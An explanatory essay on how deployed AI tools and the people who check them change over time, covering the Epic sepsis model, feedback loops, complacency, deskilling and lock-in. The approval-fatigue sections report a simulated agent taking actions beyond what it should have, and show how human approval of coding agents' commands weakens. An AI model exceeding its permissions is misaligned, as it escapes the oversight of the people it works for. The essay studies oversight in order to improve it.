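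Equipment can matter as much as codes. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared fractured and unfractured hips from similar patients, X-rayed on similar scanners with similar priority, the figure fell to 0.52. The model had evidently relied heavily on clues about how the hospital handled the patient, and buying new scanners could remove some of those clues.

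A provider can also change the software itself. Suppose the invented alert's provider sends a routine update that treats missing laboratory results differently. The alert's name, screen and sound stay the same, so nurses have no reason to suspect a change. But if the new version catches 70% of deteriorating patients, the 80% in the pilot report describes a product the hospital no longer runs. The old figure would also be out of date if the update had improved the tool. There is little published evidence on how often updates alter accuracy in practice, and the best-documented case is the Epic sepsis model.

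### When an alert prevents what it predicts

A deterioration alert is supposed to affect what happens to the patient, which makes it hard to judge afterwards whether the alert was correct. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond to the warning by giving fluids and a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure never falls, the warning looks like a false alarm in the hospital's database.

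The invented hospital's figures illustrate the size of the effect. Of the pilot's 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate without extra treatment, and the alert fires for 80 of those 100. If prompt treatment prevents deterioration in half of those 80, the records will show 40 alerts followed by deterioration and 130 with no deterioration afterward, and 60 patients will deteriorate in total.

| | Pilot | Fewer patients at risk | Treatment prevents half of predicted cases |
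|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 170 | 128 | 170 |
| Alerts followed by deterioration | 80 | 32 | 40 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 25% | 24% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 67% |
| Apparent specificity | 90% | 90% | 86% |

The predictive value is nearly the same in the last two columns, so an analyst who looked only at that figure could not tell whether the hospital had fewer patients at risk or the alert had helped to spare 40 people a serious deterioration. If treatment worked every time, all 80 correct alerts would look like false alarms, and the sensitivity calculated from the records would be zero.

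Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, demonstrated this by simulation, using a published model and a set of patient records. They changed the records as though doctors had treated more of the patients the model flagged and had prevented some of the bad outcomes. The model's apparent AUROC fell as treatment became more frequent and more effective, though the model had not changed. They warn that a hospital might respond by retraining or abandoning a tool that works. A hospital can correct the figures only with a good estimate of how many outcomes the treatment prevented, which it can't observe directly.

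Using a model can also make its predictions look correct. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that helps decide who should receive ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose it gives certain transplant patients a 9% chance of survival, and doctors withhold ECMO below 10%. Without the treatment these patients die, which seems to confirm the prediction. When engineers retrain the model on the new records, it predicts a survival rate of zero. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses models whose measured performance stays good after deployment even though their use harms patients, and finds that worse ranking can be a sign of benefit. So neither steady nor falling accuracy can show whether a tool is helping.

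Researchers usually identify sepsis cases partly by whether staff ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, it can therefore help create the record that researchers later use to count the alert as correct.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and patients do better when treatment starts early. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, developed a model that regularly scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic developed the model using data on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic's own tests gave an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

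In 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, an outside test using 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the threshold they studied, it missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%), although it generated alerts in 18% of all stays. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly.

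Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between the claimed and measured accuracy in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict the cases that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of public health agencies and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. They found that only 12% of alerts were correct. Singh attributed the disagreement to how sepsis was defined and timed, and did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

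A later Michigan study found that the model's accuracy depended heavily on when it made its predictions. *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives the accuracy as 87% when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 62% for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, when the model's ranking of patients was close to guesswork. The researchers suspected that the model's inputs partly reflected doctors' own suspicions of sepsis.

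Epic defended the tool in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, saying that in its analysis the model was more sensitive than the common scoring methods hospitals had used before, with alerts for 27% fewer patients. This is a reasonable comparison for a hospital choosing between the two, although the figures are Epic's own. It does not address the complaint that doctors learned little from the model that they did not already suspect.

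Most of the evidence suggests that the 2021 result reflects poor fit from the start, although people sometimes cite it as an example of drift. The Michigan patients entered hospital soon after the model's release, and Epic chose the billing codes and the timing of onset during development. Some ageing is possible, since the development data were already several years old. Results also varied widely between other hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 at nine hospitals in a single study, and a pooled figure of 0.65 across all the studies of the original model. An analyst who compared each year's accuracy with the year before might have found a steady 0.63 and correctly reported no drift, without detecting the poor fit.

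Epic then replaced the model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) dates version 2 to November 2022, but *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that Epic told the outlet in June 2022 that it had released an updated version the previous autumn. The original was a regression model with fixed weights. Version 2 combines many decision trees and predicts sepsis by a clinical definition, and each hospital can train it on local patients.

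Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 at four American health systems on 227,091 patient encounters between 2023 and 2025. They kept the original version running silently so they could compare the two on the same patients. Version 2 had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, its positive predictive value was between 13% and 26%, roughly double the original's but still low.

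Differences between sites show how the outcome rate affects predictive value in real data. The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth in Cleveland, with an AUROC of 0.92, but its predictive value there was only 20%. At Oregon Health & Science University, it had an AUROC of 0.85 and a predictive value of 26%. Sepsis occurred in 6.4% of the Oregon encounters in the analysis and 1.8% of those at MetroHealth.

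The number of alerts was also high. If each score was counted separately, staff would have had to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for every one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Over a whole hospital stay, the figure was 4 to 8. The 60% also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if there was no blood count yet, and excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model gave a usable early warning in only about 42% of all sepsis cases there. The researchers did not test whether version 2 saved lives.

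At all four systems, staff kept the same procedures when version 2 replaced the original, and only the model behind the alert changed. But scores from the two versions are not interchangeable. The 2021 study used an alert threshold of 6 out of 100. For version 2, the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, and Dutta and colleagues found that a threshold of 9 would have flagged 19% of patients without sepsis at their own hospitals. A hospital that kept its old threshold for version 2 would probably have had many false alerts. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the original. A doctor who says "we use the Epic sepsis model" could therefore mean either version, but the 2021 findings apply directly only to the original.

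The four-system study also allows a rough check on whether Epic's original model decayed. Michigan was one of the sites, so the model's AUROC there was at least 0.65, slightly above the 0.63 from 2018–2019. The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the comparison is loose, but it shows no sign of a decline over five years. Yang and colleagues found the steep fall in their replica, and it would be a mistake to attribute it to Epic's product.

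Hospitals can easily mistake a difference in evaluation method for drift. Dutta and colleagues tested one version of the model on one set of patients and got an AUROC of 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied version 2 without local training. The AUROC was 0.86 when they took each patient's highest relevant score and 0.62 when they assessed the predictions hour by hour. The predictive value was 14.5% with the first method and about 4% with the second. If a hospital used the first method at acceptance and the second three years later, it would report a large drop in performance even if the model performed just as well as before.

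### Models that stayed accurate

Dutta and colleagues also looked for drift in version 2 itself, week by week from March to August 2024, and detected none. The model ran silently and the hospitals did not alter it, so neither treatment in response to alerts nor a software update could have affected the result. But a hospital can go much longer than five and a half months without an event that could cause drift, such as a new coding system or a pandemic.

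In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury on older records from two German hospitals and tested them on later records up to 2021. They found no significant difference in AUROC between years for any of the three conditions at either hospital. At one hospital, the AUROC for kidney injury was 0.898 in 2020 and 0.907 in 2021. Alerts did not surge during the pandemic, unlike in the American hospitals. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but by their analysis not enough to make decisions based on the models less useful.

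Most of these researchers worked for Dedalus HealthCare, a software company, and were testing models they had built, so an independent repeat would be useful. They also removed inputs that were suspiciously closely tied to the outcome, such as tests that doctors order only after they suspect the condition, which may partly explain why the models lasted. Similarly, Yang and colleagues' network held up best when it used only vital signs and age. A diagnosis code may change meaning when the record system changes, but a pulse of 120 still means much the same thing.

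Calibration can even improve with time. *External validation of the improving partial risk adjustment in surgery (PRAIS-2) model* took a model that predicts deaths after children's heart surgery and tested it on three groups of patients from different periods. The predictions matched the actual outcomes best in the most recent group.

The closest real counterpart to the invented alert is Epic's deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care. Patel and colleagues pooled seven outside studies of the index and found an AUROC of 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own tests. Results for individual groups ranged from 0.63, among COVID-19 patients in one study, to 0.85 at one of the Yale New Haven hospitals. These studies compare performance across places more than over time, so they show that a provider's figures can be matched elsewhere, but not whether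 the index would perform as well at the same hospital five years later.

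## Why people check a familiar tool less

Even if the invented alert stays as accurate as it was in the pilot, the ward can become less safe if nurses catch fewer of the patients it misses. In the pilot, the alert missed 20 of the 100 patients who deteriorated. Suppose nurses noticed 12 of those 20 in good time by looking at the patient or the chart, leaving 8 unnoticed. Four years later the alert still misses 20 in 100, but nurses notice only 6 of them, so 14 go unnoticed. Measuring the alert's sensitivity would not reveal this change, because it is 80% both times.

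Nurses may check on patients less often because they expect the alert to fire if anything is wrong (automation complacency), or because they have decided, on good evidence, that they can do more good elsewhere (justified trust). They may also check just as often but have lost some of their ability to recognise a deteriorating patient unaided (deskilling). Habituation, a weakening response to a repeated stimulus, would mostly affect how nurses respond to alerts that do fire. After several thousand alerts, a nurse may silence the next one without really reading it.

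All four causes look much the same to a manager, who sees only that people check less, but they call for different responses. Extra training won't help a nurse who has the skill to check but doesn't, and justified trust needs no remedy.

### Telling the four causes apart

Researchers who study how people work with machines described this problem long before hospitals had AI. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recount in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline, so the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed later experiments and linked complacency to divided attention. People become complacent mainly when they have other work to do while they watch the machine,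 as a nurse with eight patients does, and this happens to experts as well as beginners.

| Cause | What has changed | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation complacency | People expect the tool to catch problems | They find fewer problems when they believe the tool is on, and as many as ever when they know it is off |
| Habituation | A repeated signal has lost its effect | Responses weaken with each repetition, and recover after a break or a change in the signal's appearance |
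| Justified trust | Errors have become rare or cheap enough to need less checking | Measured errors fell before checking did, and people check more again if the tool gets worse |
| Deskilling | People have lost ability | They find fewer problems than they used to even when the tool is off, they know it, and they have time to look |

The hospital could safely test its nurses on past patients' charts. Nurses would read some charts believing the alert was running and others knowing it was off. If they caught 12 of the 20 missed cases with the alert off and 6 with it on, they would still have the skill, and complacency would be the better explanation. If they caught 6 either way, they would probably have lost some of the skill, assuming the charts were about as difficult as the pilot's cases.

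Justified trust is harder to establish because it depends on the tool as well as the nurses. Establishing it requires knowing how often the tool is wrong and how much harm a missed error can do. The hypothetical alert still misses as many patients as it did at first, so its performance gives nurses no new reason to check less.

One cause can also lead to another. A nurse who stops looking gets less practice and may eventually lose the skill. A nurse who joined in the third year may never have learned it. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a particular danger for people who learn a job with AI from the start. The newer nurse's scores would not decline over time, so the hospital would have to compare them with those of colleagues who trained before the alert arrived.

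### When the tool misses something

Some of the clearest evidence of complacency comes from breast screening. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) describes an experiment in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eyes. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Their much better results without AI show that they had not lost the skill. The invented ward's 20 missed patients are in a similar position, because a nurse who sees no alert may assume there is nothing to find.

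The test contained far more AI errors than is normal in a clinic, and only ten readers took part. So 39% is a poor estimate for routine screening, but the comparison suggests that a missing prompt can make people less likely to notice something they could otherwise find.

People can also follow a wrong suggestion despite evidence against it, a related problem called automation bias. Sánchez describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Deskilling can't explain this either, because 50 mammograms are too few for anyone to lose a skill. In another experiment, wrong advice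 from a supposed human expert reduced doctors' accuracy to a similar extent, so some of the effect may come from taking advice in general.

People who know that an AI tool can be wrong may still miss its errors. In a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, those who received suggestions with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

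These experiments show that people can check less when a tool is present, but not whether checking declines further as the tool becomes familiar, because nobody followed the participants through months of ordinary use. Software development offers better evidence on that question, since programmers leave a dated record of their reviews.

### Code reviewers who approved more

On GitHub, where programmers develop software together, a pull request is a proposed change that other people can review before it becomes part of the software. Many pull requests now come from coding agents, AI systems that can write code, run commands and edit files with little step-by-step direction. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests in public projects. Together they had submitted 11,429 reviews over seven months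 in 2025. The researchers compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones.

Reviewers approved the code in 30.1% of their earlier reviews and 36.8% of their later ones. The researchers also divided the reviews into tenths by the reviewer's experience, which gave a larger difference:

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
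| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The rise of 6.7 points is safer to rely on than the rise of 14.5 points. For the larger figure, Yu and colleagues describe pooling all the reviews and ordering them by how many each reviewer had already done. Half of the reviewers did no more than about 17, so the last tenth of the reviews may come mostly from the most active people, who may have approved more from the beginning. The smaller figure compares each person's earlier and later reviews, which avoids most of this problem. Only 52% of reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less so and 20% did not change.

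Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved AI-written code less often than human-written code (30.7% against 37.8%). By June they approved AI-written code about 10 points more often, and approval of human-written code had fallen to 29.1%. If reviewers had become more lenient in general, they should have approved more human-written code too. But only 26 reviewers had enough AI reviews in both periods to compare the same people over time. The human-written code may also have changed. If programmers learned to give agents the easier jobs and kept the harder ones, approval would have risen for AI-written code and fallen for human-written code even if people reviewed just as carefully.

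Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the overall pattern. Reviewers may have learned from good experience that the agents deserved more trust. A growing backlog may have pushed them towards approval. Reviewers may also have become habituated, no longer inspecting the code closely after many uneventful approvals. The researchers favour habituation under a growing workload.

Yu and colleagues' main evidence is the fall in comments. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those with stable rates wrote about as many as before. They argue that people with justified trust would approve more code but inspect it just as closely. However, the fall in comments isn't very convincing evidence that reviewers inspected code less closely. Reviewers often comment because they have found a problem, so better code gives even a careful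 reader less to write about. An approval also usually needs less explanation than a request for changes, so comments would tend to fall as approvals rose, whatever the cause.

The evidence for a backlog is mixed. The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, as it would if a queue were growing. But code that had waited longer was not clearly more likely to be approved. And because this measure includes the time code spent waiting, it doesn't show whether reviewers spent more or less time reading.

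The remaining explanation, justified trust, is hard to rule out because all four of the main agents received updates during the study. The researchers offer three reasons to doubt that better code explains the result. First, a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, but the two advance together for any one reviewer, so about 17 reviews can hardly separate them. Second, the typical pull request did not get smaller, but size is a poor measure of quality. Third, people who reviewed several agents became more approving of most of them by similar amounts, but approval of all the agents would also rise if they improved at about the same time.

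Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality. An invented reviewer who sees 100 pull requests in January and another 100 in July shows how much this matters:

| | January | July, if the code improves | July, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with a serious fault | 20 | 8 | 20 |
| Faults the reviewer catches | 15 | 4 | 10 |
| Faults the reviewer approves | 5 | 4 | 10 |
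| Pull requests approved | 85 | 96 | 90 |

In both July scenarios, the reviewer catches half of the faults instead of three quarters, comments on fewer, and approves more code. Slightly fewer faults get through than in January if the code has improved, but twice as many do if it is unchanged. Researchers could tell the two scenarios apart by tracing approved code to later bug reports. Until someone does, the study is good evidence that reviewers' behaviour changed, but much weaker evidence that habituation caused the change.

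### Approval fatigue

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. When these requests keep coming, people can stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the AI company's own coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. A perfectly careful user would also approve 97% if 97 of every 100 commands were harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, so they still exercise some judgement.

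To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it never ran anything dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

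Habituation would produce the fall from 17% to 5% in the share of testers who didn't approve the command, and the fall is hard to call justified trust when the command was plainly dangerous. But about 83% of testers approved the command even when it appeared early in the session, before much repetition could have affected them. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their ordinary work, not understood the command, or cared less because the code wasn't their own. Unless Anthropic chose the moment of the dangerous prompt at random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may also have been faster and less careful from the start.

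Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most manual approvals with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. An independent replication with programmers working on their own projects would be more persuasive.

In an experiment reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. They explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. Rules that users wrote in advance blocked even fewer of these actions than approval one at a time, so an organisation can't assume that removing approval prompts will solve the problem.

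Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants said they checked more or less closely depending on the importance of the task, the possible consequences, time pressure and their trust in the agent. Checking that varies with the risk is closer to justified trust than to habituation, although people may describe themselves as more careful than they are. The researchers warn software designers not to treat repeated approvals as evidence of a lasting preference, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

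Many users go further and turn the prompts off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users have at some point bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for commands of this kind. Habituation no longer describes their behavior once the prompts are off, because they have no prompt to ignore.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

A user who stops approving every action may still be watching the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's use of Claude Code changed with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent).

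Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users who approve each step have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This interpretation is plausible, and giving up manual approval may weaken oversight less than it appears to if people who approve each command catch only 13.6% of the dangerous ones.

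Only part of the increase in interruptions is extra scrutiny. Across all users, only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and some users interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so beginners start with manual approval whether they want it or not. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, because the rate nearly doubled but users still let more than nine turns in ten run without interruption.

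The experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The analysis covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged at least about five a day. People who were always comfortable with automatic approval may have been more likely to use the tool this much, so some of the difference between new and experienced users may have existed from the start.

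Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The better results make the drop look more like justified trust. But Anthropic used Claude to judge which tasks had succeeded, so an independent measure would make the case stronger.

The 2026 evidence therefore shows fairly clearly that experienced users approve less by hand, and it gives some reason to think that they replace some of that manual approval with another kind of supervision. It does not show whether that supervision catches as many harmful actions. Users can supervise by interruption only if the agent's mistakes are visible and take time to do damage. A user can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, but may be too late if the agent has already deleted a file. The worst mistakes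 of the invented alert are silent, so a nurse who waited for something to look wrong would often step in too late.

### Whether doctors lose the skill

Doctors use colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen during the procedure. The adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

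Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 and then had it on or off depending on the date. They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. Detection fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

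In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers found no significant decline. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
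| Measure | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Timing of the later unaided procedures | AI-free days, while doctors used AI on other days | After the AI's removal |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% experienced, 31.9% less experienced |
| Later detection without AI | 22.4% | 27.2% experienced, 36.3% less experienced |

The timing may explain much of the disagreement. A Polish doctor might use AI on Monday but not on Tuesday, and could easily carry Monday's habits over. The Norwegian doctors knew the AI was gone and had time to readjust. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary and disappear after the AI is removed. If so, "deskilling" is the wrong word, because the doctors kept their ability and used less of it while AI was available.

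The speed of the Polish decline also makes a real loss of skill less likely. The doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The later period included 734 AI-assisted procedures, about 39 per doctor, although they did others that the analysis left out. It would be surprising if so little exposure had erased an ability built up over decades. Attention or motivation could change much faster, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when working without AI.

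AI may not be the cause. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The analysis adjusted for age and sex, but the new patients may have differed in other ways, and busier doctors may have spent less time on each procedure. The study has no data on how long doctors spent examining the bowel.

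Detection with AI was also low in the later period, when doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, compared with 28.4% without AI a few months before. Randomised trials have found that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points on average. If the patients and working conditions had stayed the same, doctors with AI should probably have done better than before, unless their own performance had fallen by more than the AI added. Sánchez calls the Polish result an early signal and notes that it does not show a lasting loss of skill, which seems about right.

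The Norwegian trial has different weaknesses, including an imprecise estimate. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before it was introduced (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). From a starting detection rate of 28.3%, that is compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points (to about 23.1%) to a rise of about 2. In the Polish study, the estimated odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). A lasting effect that large falls just outside the Norwegian interval, but a smaller decline, of perhaps 2 to 5 points, would fit both studies.

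Even that range may be too narrow for doctors in general, because it is based on only six experienced doctors, whose detection rates changed in very different ways. One doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, and another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%. Treating each doctor as a single observation gives an average rise of 0.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 8. That interval is too wide to rule out a decline as large as the one in Poland.

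The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI. Their detection rate was 26.7% while they used it, slightly lower than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked the software and not used it effectively. People who never came to depend on a tool lose little when they stop using it, so the trial is a weak test of what happens to people who do depend on one.

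The less experienced doctors did benefit, with detection rising from 31.9% to 39.5% during AI use. Their rate was 36.3% after the AI was removed, but most of that gain over their starting rate disappears when the analysis accounts for which doctor did each procedure. The three doctors with the lowest starting rates did only 56 of the 476 procedures in this last phase, which raised the group's average. This comparison does not adjust for differences between patients, who were older in the last phase and less often had inflammatory bowel disease. Both differences tend to raise detection, so they could have hidden a small loss of skill. Ordinary practice could also have hidden a loss, because the doctors were still learning and the last phase began long after the first.

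Other colonoscopy studies are mostly reassuring but don't settle the question. Pedersen and colleagues describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, though the doctors may have improved with time. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it "a reassuring signal". Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that trainees who learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent.

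A more informative trial would measure the same doctors' unaided detection before AI was introduced, on AI-free days while it was in use, and in the first weeks after it was removed. If detection fell during use and recovered almost immediately after removal, complacency would be the likely cause. A slow recovery, or none, would be much stronger evidence of deskilling. The researchers would need to report the first weeks separately, because the average for the whole period could look normal if doctors regained their skill through practice.

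## How assumptions and procedures become fixed around a tool

If the invented hospital finds that its alert has become less useful and that its nurses check patients less, it may still change nothing, because four years of ordinary decisions about staff, training, money and software now depend on the alert working as it did in the pilot. Even good evidence may have little effect at that point. American breast-screening clinics, for example, kept using computer-aided detection for years after large studies had found no gain in accuracy.

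### How one assumption spreads

The hospital's committee assumed that about 10% of patients would deteriorate, which was the rate on the two pilot wards. Under that assumption, a score of 30% meant a 30% risk, so the provider's engineer set the alert threshold at 30%.

Managers then planned around the results. For every 1,000 patients, they expected 170 alerts, each taking about 15 minutes of nursing time, or 43 hours of work in total, and hired a response nurse to do it. To pay for the post, they ended a night round in which a senior nurse looked for patients who were getting worse. Trainers taught new nurses that about half of all alerts are right. An insurer agreed to pay a small fee for each patient the alert covered. The purchasing department signed a five-year contract under which the provider charges for changes to the settings. The IT department linked the alert to the hospital's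 bed-management software, which now counts each alert as a possible intensive care admission.

Each of these decisions was reasonable, and none required anyone to recheck the 10% deterioration rate. Then the hospital opens its surgical wards and the rate falls to 4%. A score of 30% now means a risk of only about 14%, and the threshold would have to rise to about 53% to mark a 30% risk again. An engineer could enter the new threshold in a minute, but several other things would have to change with it.

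| Where the old threshold matters | What would have to change | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing | The response nurse's hours and the cancelled night round | Nursing managers |
| Training | Course material and what existing staff expect of an alert | Trainers and ward staff |
| Payment | The terms on which the insurer pays its fee | The insurer |
| Contract | The settings, at a charge, followed by new tests | The provider |
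| Other software | The forecast of intensive care admissions | The IT department and intensive care |

Correcting the alert's threshold without restoring the senior nurse's round could make the ward less safe. Patients whose real risk is 20% would stop triggering alerts, and the nurse who might once have found them no longer makes the round.

### Forgotten assumptions and expensive ones

The new medical director might find the threshold unchanged for either of two reasons. Perhaps nobody remembers that it depends on a 10% deterioration rate, because the engineer who set it has left and staff think of 30% as a property of the software. Or perhaps several people know it is out of date but have decided it is not worth correcting.

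The director can usually tell which by asking staff why the threshold is 30%. If they can't explain it, the assumption has been lost, and a written record made at acceptance would have helped. If they can explain the number and why they haven't changed it, a better record would help very little, because they need money or someone with the authority to make five departments change at once.

Leaving a known error alone can be sensible. Suppose that correcting the threshold would save nursing time worth £30,000 a year. The correction might have cost £5,000 in the alert's first month but £100,000 in its fourth year, after the hospital had connected its other systems to the alert. If the hospital plans to replace the alert in two years, the correction would save £60,000 and cost £100,000, so a careful manager would wait. But that calculation leaves out any harm to patients, who bear most of the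 harm while the manager's budget pays for the correction. Staff may also have lost the skill to work without the tool, which would make withdrawing it more expensive.

### The Collingridge dilemma and path dependence

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know which of its effects will matter. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He advised favouring decisions that people can detect as mistakes and reverse cheaply, since nobody can foresee every mistake. The hospital could have followed this advice by keeping the night round for a year, or by negotiating free changes to the settings.

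The dilemma is a tendency with exceptions. Four American health systems kept the same procedures when they replaced Epic's original sepsis model with version 2. This shows that an organisation can sometimes swap a tool fairly easily, but it also suggests that the work around a tool can be harder to change than the tool itself.

A related idea in economics is path dependence, in which early events limit later choices. Paul David's well-known example, from 1985, is the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned QWERTY because employers had QWERTY machines, and employers bought those machines because typists knew the layout. Each new user gave the next one more reason to make the same choice, whether or not the layout was the best available.

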